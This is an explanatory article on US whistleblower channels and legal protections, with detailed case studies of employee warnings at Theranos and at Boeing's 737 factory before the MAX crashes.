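# Employee warnings that reached regulators or the public before industrial failures

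## Whom an employee can warn, and what the law protects

An employee warning is a statement by a current or former worker, to anyone able to act on it, that a company's product, plant or conduct is unsafe or deceptive. Such warnings preceded several well-known industrial failures. Workers at the blood-testing company Theranos, the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, the oil company BP in Alaska and OceanGate, which operated the *Titan* submersible, all raised objections before the public learned of the problems. Since 2024, employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also given warnings.

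### Inside the company, to a regulator, in public

Most warnings start in an internal channel, such as a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. The people who receive them can often stop a production line the same day, but they would also have to pay for the stoppage.

An external channel takes a warning outside the company, to a regulator, a legislature, a court or the press. A regulator can enter a plant and impose penalties, and it usually keeps the worker's name from the employer. A newspaper cannot enter a plant or impose penalties, but it reaches customers, investors and legislators at once. Some workers prefer an intermediary, an outsider who passes on their information without naming them.

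These routes overlap. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Department of Labor's workplace safety agency, may act on a news report about a hazard. A warning given to the press may therefore still reach an inspector, though later than a direct complaint would. The manual also allows a lawyer, a relative, a member of the clergy or a nonprofit group to complain on a worker's behalf, normally with the worker's approval.

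The time between a warning and a failure matters a great deal in judging whether anybody could have prevented the failure. Suppose an engineer tells her manager in March that a valve is corroding, the valve bursts in June, and she writes to the regulator in July. The manager had three months to act, but the regulator learned of the problem only after the valve burst. If she had written in April, it would be fair to ask what the regulator did in May. The content of a warning matters as much as its date, so a warning about valves does not count as a forecast of an electrical fire, even at the same plant. People tend to remember a warning as more specific after a disaster, so a dated letter is better evidence than a recollection. Dates also affect the worker's own case, since an employer who dismissed her before learning of her complaint cannot have dismissed her for making it.

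### From complaint to sanction

Regulators differ in their procedures, but OSHA publishes its own in enough detail to follow a complaint from one desk to the next.

At intake, OSHA staff ask what the hazard is, how many people it endangers, whether the employer knows and whether there have been near misses. They then classify the complaint as formal or non-formal. A formal complaint must allege in writing a violation or an imminent danger that exposes employees to harm, and at least one current employee or a representative must sign it. All other complaints are non-formal, including a telephone call that nobody follows up with a signed copy. OSHA gives current employees five working days to sign. A worker who has resigned or lost her job cannot file a formal complaint in her own name.

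A complaint may first reach an office that lacks jurisdiction over it. An OSHA area office forwards a complaint that belongs to another office, and in states with their own approved safety programs, OSHA sends it to the state. OSHA also receives referrals from police, fire departments, other agencies and its own whistleblower investigators. It handles dangers to employees, so a product that harms only customers falls to another agency, and the worker may not know which one. Each handover takes time, and an office may assume that another is handling the complaint.

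The area director then decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a violation or hazard exists. If not, the complaint ends there. The director may also decline to inspect on a substantial belief that the employer has fixed the problem or is fixing it. Someone who filed formally receives the reasons in writing and can ask for a review, but under the manual, someone who filed non-formally gets notice only "if possible".

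OSHA handles a complaint it accepts through either an inquiry or an on-site inspection. In an inquiry, OSHA telephones the employer, describes the alleged hazard, and asks the employer to investigate and reply in writing within five working days. OSHA normally makes no visit if the reply looks adequate and the complainant does not dispute it, but it inspects if the reply is inadequate or never comes. A valid formal complaint normally leads straight to an inspection, as does an allegation of a potentially serious hazard, whether or not it is signed. When a formal complaint alleges a serious hazard, the inspection normally begins within five working days.

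Inspectors responding to a complaint generally examine only the hazards that the worker listed, according to OSHA, though they may cite other violations in plain sight and can widen the inspection at their discretion. A worker who reports a symptom but misses its cause may therefore get a narrow inspection. After the inspection, OSHA writes to the complainant about each item, either reporting a citation or explaining why there is none. The sanction is the citation and its proposed penalty. OSHA can cite only violations that exist now or existed in the past six months, as the agency explained in *How to File a Safety and Health Complaint*, so a delayed complaint can come too late for a citation.

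Staffing also limits OSHA's ability to respond to warnings. The agency ranks employee complaints third, behind imminent dangers and accidents that have killed people or put several in hospital. The Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, a fall of 13%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). In its budget papers, the department listed 1,797 full-time positions across OSHA for fiscal 2025 and 1,639 for 2026, and requested 1,550 for 2027.

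### Is the plant dangerous, or did the company punish the worker?

A retaliation complaint is a separate proceeding from the safety complaints described above. It alleges that a company dismissed, demoted, threatened or sued a worker, or put them under surveillance, for giving a warning. The official who hears it may have no authority over the hazard.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the safety allegation and keeps the worker's identity from the company, according to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*. OSHA examines the alleged punishment, which requires telling the company who is complaining and of what. The FAA can suspend or revoke certificates and impose civil penalties, according to *FAA and OSHA Enter into Agreement to Strengthen Enforcement of AIR21 Whistleblower*, a summary by the employment law firm Zuckerman Law. OSHA can order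 the company to give the worker her job back. She may get that order while aircraft with the defect she reported are still flying, or be refused it even though she was right about the defect.

One dispute can produce claims under two statutes. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act* (2026) gives the example of an air ambulance crew whose employer gave them written warnings after they complained about mold in their bunkhouse. They said the mold was making them ill, a workplace health concern, and that they might be too ill to fly safely, an aviation safety concern. They have 30 days to file a claim under the workplace statute and 90 days under the aviation statute.

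Filing a complaint also gives a worker no special status, and the FAA says the aviation statute helps her "only after the fact of discrimination".

### Protection by sector

US law prohibits retaliation for a warning only if the warning's content and recipient meet the conditions of a particular statute. Such a warning is called a protected disclosure. Congress has written these conditions industry by industry. OSHA investigates retaliation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and 24 other federal statutes, according to the legal news service JD Supra. JD Supra also reports that OSHA's 2027 budget document includes a suggestion to move the other 24 to a new civil rights office in the Labor Department.

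The aviation statute, known as AIR21, dates from 2000. The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001) prohibited retaliation by any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier", and its *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2015) still applied the prohibition to airlines and their contractors. An employee of an aircraft manufacturer therefore also had to show that the manufacturer was an airline's contractor. This was possible, since OSHA cites a ruling that treated a maker of aircraft parts as one. The *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020) extended the prohibition to holders of FAA design and production certificates and to their suppliers. Congress passed it after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, as The National Law Review recounted in *How Many Whistleblowers Does It Take to Make Flying Safe*.

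Congress enacted the pipeline provision on December 17, 2002 (OSHA, 2004), and a worker whose employer punished him before then had no claim under it. *Section 116 of the Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) later extended the protection to former employees and gave workers a way to take their claims to federal court. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the oldest and broadest of the three provisions, covers workplace safety in general and gives the worker the least control over the case.

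| | AIR21 (aviation) | Pipeline provision | Section 11(c) (workplace safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose employees | Airlines, holders of FAA design and production certificates, their contractors and suppliers | Owners and operators of pipeline facilities, their contractors | Private employers generally |
| Deadline for a retaliation complaint | 90 days | 180 days | 30 days |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs | The same | Reinstatement, back pay and other relief a court finds appropriate |
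| Route to federal court | Appeal after the Labor Department's final decision | The same, or the worker's own lawsuit if 210 days pass without a final decision | The Secretary of Labor sues; the worker cannot |

The last row may matter more than the remedies. Under OSHA's text of the *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, the Secretary of Labor brings the lawsuit. According to an OSHA fact sheet, if the agency dismisses the claim, the worker has 15 days to ask for an internal review. An aviation worker can go further, to a hearing before an administrative law judge, then the department's review board, then a federal appeals court. She must stay in that sequence however long it takes, while a pipeline worker can leave it.

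AIR21 and the pipeline provision use the same test of proof, which is fairly generous to the worker. She has to show that the employer knew or suspected she had given the warning, which can be difficult if she took care to stay anonymous. She also has to show that the warning was a contributing factor in her punishment, meaning that it affected the decision in any way, alone or with other causes. The employer can then avoid liability only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

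Protection also depends on who receives the warning. Both statutes cover reports to the employer and to the federal government, so a worker who warns only the employer can still have a claim. The pipeline provision, which OSHA publishes as *Pipeline Safety Improvement (PSIA)*, also covers testimony before Congress. Neither text lists the press among the recipients.

### The requirement of a violation

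A protected report usually concerns a breach of law. *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, OSHA's full text of AIR21, covers information about "any violation or alleged violation" of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. The pipeline provision uses similar wording.

OSHA interprets the requirement with some latitude, so the worker need not name the rule or be right about it. According to the desk aid, she must actually believe that a violation has occurred or is likely to, and a reasonable person with her training and experience must be able to share that belief. Her report must also be specific enough to investigate. A complaint that mechanics have been told not to write up defects would pass, but "Management doesn't care about safety" would probably fail.

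One argument for protecting only reports of suspected violations is that the employer and the labor judge can measure a complaint against a fixed rule, without having to settle every engineering disagreement in an employment hearing. But this leaves out workers who see a danger that no rule addresses. An engineer may reasonably believe that a design is unsafe even though it meets every applicable standard, but she is protected only if she reasonably believes there was a violation. The gap is widest where a technology is new and the regulator has written few or no rules for it, which is one reason legislators have begun to draft separate statutes for employees of AI companies.

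Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects a worker who files a complaint under the Act or exercises a right under it. OSHA does not expect her to know whether anyone has broken a standard. But the Act concerns hazards to people at work, so it may not cover a warning about a laboratory test that gives patients false results but injures no employees.

### What a worker can sign away

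Contracts also restrict what a worker can say, whether or not a statute covers her industry. A confidentiality agreement, which companies commonly ask for at hiring, forbids her to disclose the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, even using public information, so she could breach it by repeating a newspaper's account with an unfriendly comment. Companies often ask workers to sign one when they leave and make money conditional on signing. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example among AI companies. A company can sue over a breach or withhold what it promised to pay. Often it doesn't have to do either, because a worker who can't afford a lawsuit will keep quiet if the company mentions one.

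The legal limits on such contracts again depend on the subject and recipient of the warning. The pipeline provision states that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the worker's rights under it, and it voids any advance agreement to arbitrate such disputes privately. AIR21 has no equivalent clause.

The limit on silencing employees that covers the most industries is rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. The rule forbids any person to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for certain information from the legal representation of a client. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to that employee without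 the consent of the company's lawyers. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, publishes the rule as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) took effect on August 12, 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *SEC Charges More Public Companies for Confidentiality Agreements That Might Deter Whistleblowers*. The SEC did not announce its first settlement under the rule until April 1, 2015, in a case over an employee confidentiality agreement, according to Proskauer's *SEC Announces Enforcement Action Regarding Employee Confidentiality Agreement* (2015). Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies* counts five more companies that settled in 2023 over agreements or practices that the SEC regarded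 as potential obstacles to reporting. A federal court has also applied the rule to agreements with investors, in a case against a sports memorabilia auctioneer that Mondaq described in *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors From Whistleblowing*. Bishop reported seven further settlements in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* and questioned whether the SEC had the power to apply the rule so broadly.

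SEC rule 21F-17 helps a worker with a safety concern only if she can connect the danger to investors, for instance by alleging that the company told them a product worked when its own tests showed otherwise. She can then take the evidence to the SEC, and the company may not use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. The rule does not protect her if she gives the same evidence to a reporter.

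## Theranos: complaints to New York State and to the federal laboratory regulator

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The company began selling tests to the public in late 2013, mostly at Walgreens drugstores around Phoenix, and investors came to value it at $9 billion. Theranos designed its own machine, the Edison, to test the drops. In *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, Carreyrou (2015) reported that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from manufacturers such as Siemens. A former senior employee told him that the Edison handled 15 of the more than 240 tests Theranos offered in December 2014. Theranos disputed that number.

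Tyler Shultz, a research engineer, and Erika Cheung, a laboratory technician, worked at Theranos in the months when it started testing the public. Both came to believe that the Edison was giving patients wrong results, and each eventually told a government agency. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board.

### How outsiders check a laboratory's accuracy

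The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets testing instruments before their makers can sell them to laboratories. Theranos kept its Edison instruments in its own laboratory instead of selling them, so it could start testing patients without FDA approval. The remaining checks were oversight by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories, and proficiency testing.

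Several times a year, an accredited organization sends each laboratory samples whose contents the laboratory does not know. The laboratory measures the samples, reports its results, and passes if the results are close to the average for a peer group, usually laboratories with the same kind of instrument.

Passing a proficiency test is evidence that patients' results are accurate only if the laboratory tests the samples the same way it tests patients' blood. Federal rules therefore require it to use its "routine methods" on them. Suppose a laboratory measures patients' vitamin D on a machine that reads 30% too low, but keeps an accurate machine in another room. If it runs the proficiency samples on the accurate machine, it will pass every round while its patients keep getting low results. The examiner receives only a number and cannot tell which machine produced it, so this kind of breach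 is hard to detect without an insider's help.

In early 2014, Theranos staff split some proficiency samples in two and ran one half on Edisons and the other on machines bought from other companies. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. Former employees told Carreyrou that Theranos was routinely using Edisons to run all four tests for patients. One employee asked Sunny Balwani, the company's president and chief operating officer, which set of results to report. Balwani replied, copying Holmes, that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". According to the former employees, he then told the laboratory to stop running proficiency samples on Edisons and report only the results from the other machines.

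Theranos's general counsel, Heather King, said that the Edison had no peer group and that preservatives in the samples could distort its results, so the company assessed it by an alternative procedure. This defense has some merit, since a peer average means little for an instrument that no other laboratory owns, and preservatives might explain part of the gap. But a good result on a Siemens machine does not show whether an Edison is accurate. If the samples could not test the Edison, the case for its accuracy rested on Theranos's own experiments, some of which Shultz had seen.

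### What Tyler Shultz saw

Before a laboratory offers a new test, it tries the test on samples whose status it already knows and writes up the results in a validation report. The report includes the test's sensitivity, which is the share of infected people it correctly identifies. According to The Wall Street Journal's 2016 profile of Shultz, one Edison report put the sensitivity of a test for a sexually transmitted infection at 95%, but Shultz found sensitivities of 65% and 80% in the two sets of experiments behind the report.

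If 1,000 infected people took the test, the laboratory would wrongly tell 50 of them that they were clear at 95% sensitivity, 200 at 80% and 350 at 65%. Each of those people might go untreated and infect someone else. Pooling the experiments cannot produce the claimed 95%, because any average of 65% and 80% lies between the two. Somebody must have excluded results, reclassified them or brought in other data. A laboratory can have legitimate reasons to exclude a result, but its validation report should give them.

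Shultz also saw failures in quality control, the laboratory's daily check of its machines. Staff test a sample with a known value, and if the reading falls outside a set range, they are supposed to find out why before they report any patient's result.

### New York's answer

Shultz went to a regulator before he wrote to Holmes. In March 2014, under the alias Colin Ramirez, he told New York State's public-health laboratory that Theranos might have manipulated proficiency testing (PT). Stephanie Shulman, director of the state's program for evaluating clinical laboratories, replied that the practices he described would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT cheating". She referred him to the investigations unit. The state health department confirmed to Carreyrou that it received a formal complaint in April 2014 and forwarded it to CMS, the federal laboratory regulator.

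New York understood the complaint and passed it on, but there is no sign that it investigated. Shulman's answer was also conditional, since she was relying on an anonymous correspondent's description of the practices. Forwarding the complaint was reasonable because the laboratory was in Newark, California, and CMS enforces the federal rules.

It is much less clear what CMS did next. Carreyrou, writing eighteen months later, reported that New York had forwarded the complaint but mentioned no CMS visit or inquiry in response. An inspector could easily have checked the allegation by comparing the machine used for each proficiency sample with the machine used for patients that week. About a dozen doctors and nurses also complained about test results between late 2013 and late 2014, but they complained to Theranos. Arizona's attorney general and health department told Carreyrou that they had received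 no complaints.

On April 11, 2014, Shultz emailed Holmes about the failed quality-control checks and other practices in the laboratory. Balwani, who by the former employees' account had ordered the change in proficiency testing a few weeks earlier, answered for her. Dark Daily, a news service for the laboratory industry, reports that Balwani belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics and his knowledge of laboratory science, and that Shultz resigned the day after he sent the email. He had been a full-time employee for eight months.

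### Erika Cheung and the inspectors' arrival

Cheung left Theranos in 2014 too. In September 2015 she wrote to CMS, alleging that managers had kept staff testing patients on Edisons despite signs that the machines were inaccurate. According to Dark Daily, she later testified that she went to the authorities because Theranos "had gone to extreme lengths" to cover up what was happening in the laboratory.

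CMS inspected the Newark laboratory between September and November 2015, according to BioPharma Dive. The documents are mixed on whether Cheung's complaint prompted the inspection.

CMS certifies laboratories for two years at a time. It had cited problems at Newark after an inspection in 2013, as Entrepreneur noted, so a routine visit was due around 2015 whether or not anyone complained. Engadget's *US government says Theranos lab jeopardizes patients' health* (2016) reports that CMS called the visit a recertification survey, which is the routine kind, in a letter of January 25, 2016. Theranos called it "scheduled". In its next letter, *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), dated March 18, CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey", so at least one complaint was formally part of the inspection. CMS does not say whose complaint it was when describing the survey. Cheung's is the obvious candidate,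 though the complaint that New York forwarded in April 2014 would also fit.

Carreyrou's article appeared in mid-October, after the inspectors had started and before they finished their work on site on November 20, so it cannot have prompted the visit. He had been asking Holmes for an interview for more than five months, and regulators may have heard about his questions, but CMS gave only recertification and a complaint as its grounds. FDA inspectors had already visited the same Newark building on ten days between August 25 and September 16, as Dark Daily worked out from their reports.

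Theranos would probably have been inspected in late 2015 even if Cheung had not complained. Her complaint may have changed the date of the inspection, and more plausibly changed what the inspectors looked for. A routine inspection could easily have concentrated on the machines Theranos had bought from other manufacturers, which ran most of its tests.

### What the inspectors confirmed

CMS found that the laboratory had failed five of the conditions, or broad requirements, for keeping its certificate. They covered hematology (tests of blood cells and clotting), analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff. In the letter of January 25, the agency declared that the hematology failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS uses the term when a laboratory's violations have caused serious injury or death, or are likely to at any time, according to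 The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016).

This was the most serious finding, and it mostly concerned the ordinary machines. One example was a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of blood thinners. Westgard, in *Another thing about Theranos*, quotes the inspectors' figures for a control sample that the laboratory ran on a Siemens machine between April and September 2015. On 32 of 69 days, the reading was more than two standard deviations below the expected value. On a working machine, chance would produce one or two such days. The staff did not rerun the control on 23 of those 32 days, and on one day in September they ran it twelve times without getting an acceptable value. Theranos still reported clotting results to patients. The inspectors counted 81 patients who received them, according to Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*.

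Westgard criticizes the staff, who could not run standard equipment properly and were also in charge of an experimental device. The criticism is fair, but it also means that the headline finding was not about the Edison, the main subject of Shultz's and Cheung's complaints.

The inspectors also found many problems with the Edison. It failed 29% of its quality-control checks in October 2014, according to MD+DI (2016). The failure rate was 87% for one hormone-related test, and it was 22% for the prostate marker in April and May 2015. CMS also cited the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014. On April 11, Shultz had emailed Holmes about failed checks, so when Balwani dismissed his email, the laboratory had no proper procedure for deciding whether a check had failed. Theranos replied that it had run controls before May 15, which CMS accepted as true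 but considered irrelevant.

The laboratory's paperwork had similar gaps. Theranos began testing patients for SHBG, a protein that binds testosterone, on July 28, 2014, but the laboratory director did not approve the test's validation report until almost fourteen months later, on September 19, 2015, the same month the CMS inspection began.

### Did CMS clear Theranos of cheating?

In its public response to the January letter, Theranos listed press allegations on which it said CMS had "issued no findings". These included claims of cheating on proficiency tests, that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite known problems, and that diluting small samples had made results inaccurate. Few outsiders could check this at the time. CMS told KQED, for *How Theranos put patients in immediate jeopardy*, that it would release its detailed list of deficiencies only after approving the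 company's plan of correction. A redacted version came out at the end of March.

On cheating, the claim looks accurate. The rule that laboratories must treat proficiency samples like patients' samples belongs to a separate condition, and that condition is not among the five that CMS said Theranos had failed. CMS did fault the company over proficiency testing in three items of the March letter, but they concern other matters:

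- Theranos had not properly investigated a result for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase that the examiner had left ungraded.
- It had passed a test of blood-cell identification with a score of 80% but had not documented what it did about the wrong answer.
- For troponin, a marker of heart damage, it had explained that its Siemens machine had no peer group. CMS compared its results with those of all participating laboratories and found four out of five unacceptable.

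The troponin item seems to conflict with King's statement to Carreyrou that Theranos had never failed proficiency testing. The statement may be formally correct if nobody had graded those samples.

Still, "no findings" meant much less than Theranos implied. CMS did not find that the company had handled the samples of early 2014 correctly, or that Balwani had given no such order. Theranos conceded to Carreyrou that it had run leftover samples on Edisons, that the results had differed, and that Balwani had issued instructions, which King defended as proper. The remaining dispute was whether the rules allowed the practice. Shulman thought that the practice, as the complaint described it, broke them. CMS had access to the alternative procedure and did not cite Theranos under the condition that applied.

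The claim about managers also calls for caution. The inspectors recorded failed controls and the patient results that followed, but an inspection report of this kind lists deficiencies and seldom establishes who ordered what. According to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos In Court* (2022), however, Sarah Bennett, one of the inspectors, later testified that she had reported deficiencies to Balwani "every day" during the inspection. She said she was surprised to learn months afterward that Theranos had not invalidated the tests she had flagged.

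### From the January letter to the sanctions

CMS gave Theranos ten days to correct the problems, then extended the deadline to February 12, 2016. The company said publicly that the inspection "does not reflect the current state of the lab". It added that its Arizona laboratory, which the findings did not cover, now processed over 90% of its tests.

CMS rejected the response almost item by item on March 18. Theranos had cited exhibits that were missing or empty. It had recorded a quality check on a batch of culture plates four days before the plates arrived, and a reviewer had signed the form without noticing. The validation protocol it sent CMS for its own devices allowed repeated measurements of the same sample to vary by 20%, while the version it had shown the inspectors earlier allowed 15%, and Theranos did not explain the change.

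Theranos's plan for past Edison results was even looser. The company proposed to void patients' results from periods when control readings had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) above 30%, and to let the others stand. At 30%, if a patient's true value is 4.0, about a third of readings will fall below 2.8 or above 5.2.

CMS proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate and fine Theranos $10,000 a day. It imposed the sanctions on July 7, 2016, in a 33-page notice, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. Revocation also barred the laboratory's owners and operators, including Holmes, from owning or running any laboratory for at least two years. The hematology restriction took effect on July 15 and the revocation was due on September 5, according to G2 Intelligence's *Democratic Committee Leaders and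 CMS Present Latest Challenges to Theranos*. Theranos gave notice of an appeal in August, as Fortune (2016) reported. In a later settlement, CMS left the certificates in place and cut the penalty to $30,000, and Theranos agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

Ten months passed between Cheung's complaint and the sanctions. Counting from Shultz's first message to New York, it took more than two years.

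### Lawyers and private investigators

Theranos had its lawyers pursue both of them in 2015, after it began to suspect them of talking to The Wall Street Journal. Shultz told the newspaper in 2016 that company lawyers had surprised him at his grandfather's house, accused him of leaking trade secrets and pressed him to sign papers, which he refused to do. Theranos never sued him, but by his account his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees in response to the possibility that it would.

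Cheung received a letter threatening litigation. She has said that it came to a temporary address that she had given to almost nobody, so she concluded that someone was watching her. Shultz has said that private investigators followed him. According to Dark Daily, Holmes testified under cross-examination that Theranos had hired a law firm and threatened Cheung to protect its trade secrets, and she acknowledged that Cheung's concerns had proved correct.

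A lawyer for Theranos also threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, a biochemist at the company, after she told Carreyrou that her husband had said nothing was working. Company representatives visited patients and medical staff who had spoken to Carreyrou and asked them to sign statements that he had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused.

The federal protections described earlier would have helped Shultz and Cheung very little, because the company was threatening them over conversations with a newspaper. Cheung received her letter in the summer of 2015 and then wrote to CMS, which she testified she did "despite the risk".

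### The voided tests and the verdicts

Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director after the inspection, reviewed the Edison's record. At first he seems to have accepted the company's explanation. On March 31, 2016, Balwani circulated a press statement that the deficiencies concerned how Theranos had used certain technologies and not the "fundamental integrity of the technologies themselves". In an email later shown at trial, Das wrote that the wording was accurate in his opinion (Das and Balwani, 2016). By May, Theranos had withdrawn two years of Edison results.

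Das later testified that he had voided every Edison test from 2014 and 2015 and had told Holmes that the machines "were not performing from the very beginning", Dark Daily reported. He said Holmes had blamed poor quality control instead. Doctors received corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 voided results. Das's review of the effect on patients found a possible impact for every Edison test the laboratory had reported. No outside body retested those patients, so nobody knows how many of the results were wrong. But Das, the company's laboratory director, had decided that doctors could not rely on any of them, which is what Shultz and Cheung had been saying since 2014.

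Federal prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with two schemes, according to *Order Re* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). One was to defraud investors with false claims about Theranos's technology, finances and contracts. The other was to defraud doctors and patients by selling tests the two executives knew were unreliable. Cheung testified for the prosecution at both trials.

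On January 3, 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors, and the court later sentenced her to 135 months in prison, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023). The jury acquitted her on the four counts that concerned patients and could not agree on three more about investors. To convict her on the patient counts, the jurors had to find that she personally intended to defraud paying patients, so the acquittals do not show that the tests worked. In July 2022 a different jury convicted Balwani, who had overseen the laboratory and answered Shultz's email, on every count against him, including the ones about patients.

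## Boeing: a production manager's warnings about the 737 factory

In 2018 Boeing assembled all of its 737s, including the 737 MAX, the newest version, at one factory in Renton, Washington. Two of the MAX aircraft built there that year crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019.

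Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked the head of the 737 program to stop the production line in June 2018, nearly five months before the first crash. He had served 30 years in the Navy, where he commanded a squadron, and had worked at Boeing since 2008. Unlike Shultz and Cheung at Theranos, he took his concerns only to his own company until after the second crash. He described these events to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019) and attached his emails and letters, which the committee published as *Captain Edward F. Pierson* (2019).

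### The factory in 2018

Boeing planned to raise production at Renton from 47 aircraft a month to 52 in June 2018, and to 57 in 2019. The factory was already behind schedule. Fuselages and engines were arriving late, and according to Pierson, hundreds of other parts from dozens of suppliers were late too.

A late part on an assembly line causes problems beyond the delay itself. Each aircraft moves through a fixed series of positions, and the crew at each position has the tools, parts and space for a particular set of jobs. If a bundle of wires arrives three days late, the aircraft has moved on, and an electrician has to install the wires somewhere else, perhaps outdoors, around work that other crews have since finished. Pierson called this "out of sequence" work. Workers may have to reopen a completed area, and they can easily miss an inspection when the job happens at the wrong time and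 place.

By June 9, Renton had 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside the building. Pierson testified that more than ten times the normal number of jobs were behind schedule, and that the share of aircraft leaving the factory on time routinely dropped below 10%. Planned overtime more than doubled. Aratani and Duncan reported in *Former Boeing manager warned company about 737 Max production* (2019) that employees were working seven days a week. Some went more than five weeks without a day off, according to *Following Whistleblower Testimony, FAA Administrator Vows to Investigate Boeing* (2019), a post by Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represents Pierson. Boeing brought in hundreds of workers from its plant in Everett, but the crews who had to train them were already overworked. Boeing was also short of electricians, technicians and, particularly on weekends, quality inspectors.

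Managers had canceled the short daily meetings in which crews went over what the last shift had and had not finished. They replaced these with one large meeting per shift, where program leaders questioned lower-level managers about delays in front of a hundred or more colleagues. Staff tracked the work with handwritten sticky notes on the walls. Pierson said crews were often unsure which jobs the previous shift had completed properly.

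Pierson testified that the defects workers recorded in Boeing's production database rose by more than 30%. Higher output cannot account for that, since even the planned increase from 47 to 52 aircraft was only 11%. Many of the defects involved electrical wiring, including chafed, cut and pinched wires. The database includes only defects that somebody caught, so the increase could mean that more mistakes were also getting through, as Pierson feared, or that inspectors were catching the additional mistakes.

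In a statement responding to his testimony, Boeing acknowledged that senior leaders had known about "production challenges" in 2018 and said they had put significant resources into solving them. It denied that the disruption had anything to do with the crashes and said that every aircraft goes through rigorous inspection before delivery.

Other employees had complained of pressure before the 2018 backlog. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter to colleagues by DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House committee's investigation of the MAX.

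### The request to stop the line

On Saturday, June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the vice president and general manager of the 737 program, bypassing several levels of management. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure led employees to skip established steps, deliberately or without noticing. As examples of what could go wrong, he listed workmanship mistakes, missed inspection items, incomplete paperwork and unrecognized test failures. He wrote that he was worried about "inadvertently imbedding safety hazard(s) into our airplanes" and that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant to put his family on one. He recommended that Boeing shut down the line until crews had finished the aircraft outside.

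Campbell replied before seven the next morning. He thanked Pierson for "some great insight", told him that safety and quality came ahead of the schedule, and promised to remind his teams of this. He did not respond to the suggestion of a shutdown.

The two men met on July 18. Pierson says he repeated his recommendation and Campbell answered, "We can't do that. I can't do that." Pierson said he had seen the military shut down operations over less serious safety problems. According to Pierson, Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Campbell did agree to look at overtime records and to have engineering and quality staff analyze recent defects in case Boeing needed to alert its customers.

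The documents support some parts of this account better than others. Pierson's request to stop the line is in his email of June 9. The day after the meeting, he sent Campbell a written summary that covered overtime, the daily meetings and the promised analysis but left out the request and Campbell's refusal. Campbell's remark about profit first appears in an email from Pierson to Boeing's lawyers in February 2019, after the Lion Air crash but ten months before his testimony. Boeing did not deny the remark in its statement.

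Pierson retired on August 1, 2018, two weeks after the meeting. He describes his retirement as voluntary and did not allege retaliation in his testimony, so AIR21, the aviation whistleblower statute, was not involved. He later told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, that he did not know whether Campbell had carried out the analysis.

### Letters to Boeing after the first crash

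The Lion Air aircraft made its first flight on July 30, two days before Pierson retired, so Boeing built it during the weeks he was complaining about. The airline took delivery on August 13, and the aircraft crashed eleven weeks later. Indonesia's preliminary report, published in November, did not mention production. Pierson phoned Boeing's communications office several times and asked to speak to the employees assisting the investigation, but nobody called him back.

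On December 19 he wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive. He asked for help reaching Boeing's lead on the investigation and warned that his information "isn't favorable to Boeing", but did not describe the factory. He said he would go to the FAA, the NTSB or the Indonesian investigators if he had not spoken to that person before January 7. He explained that he was trying Boeing first because he thought it could deal with his concerns faster than any government agency.

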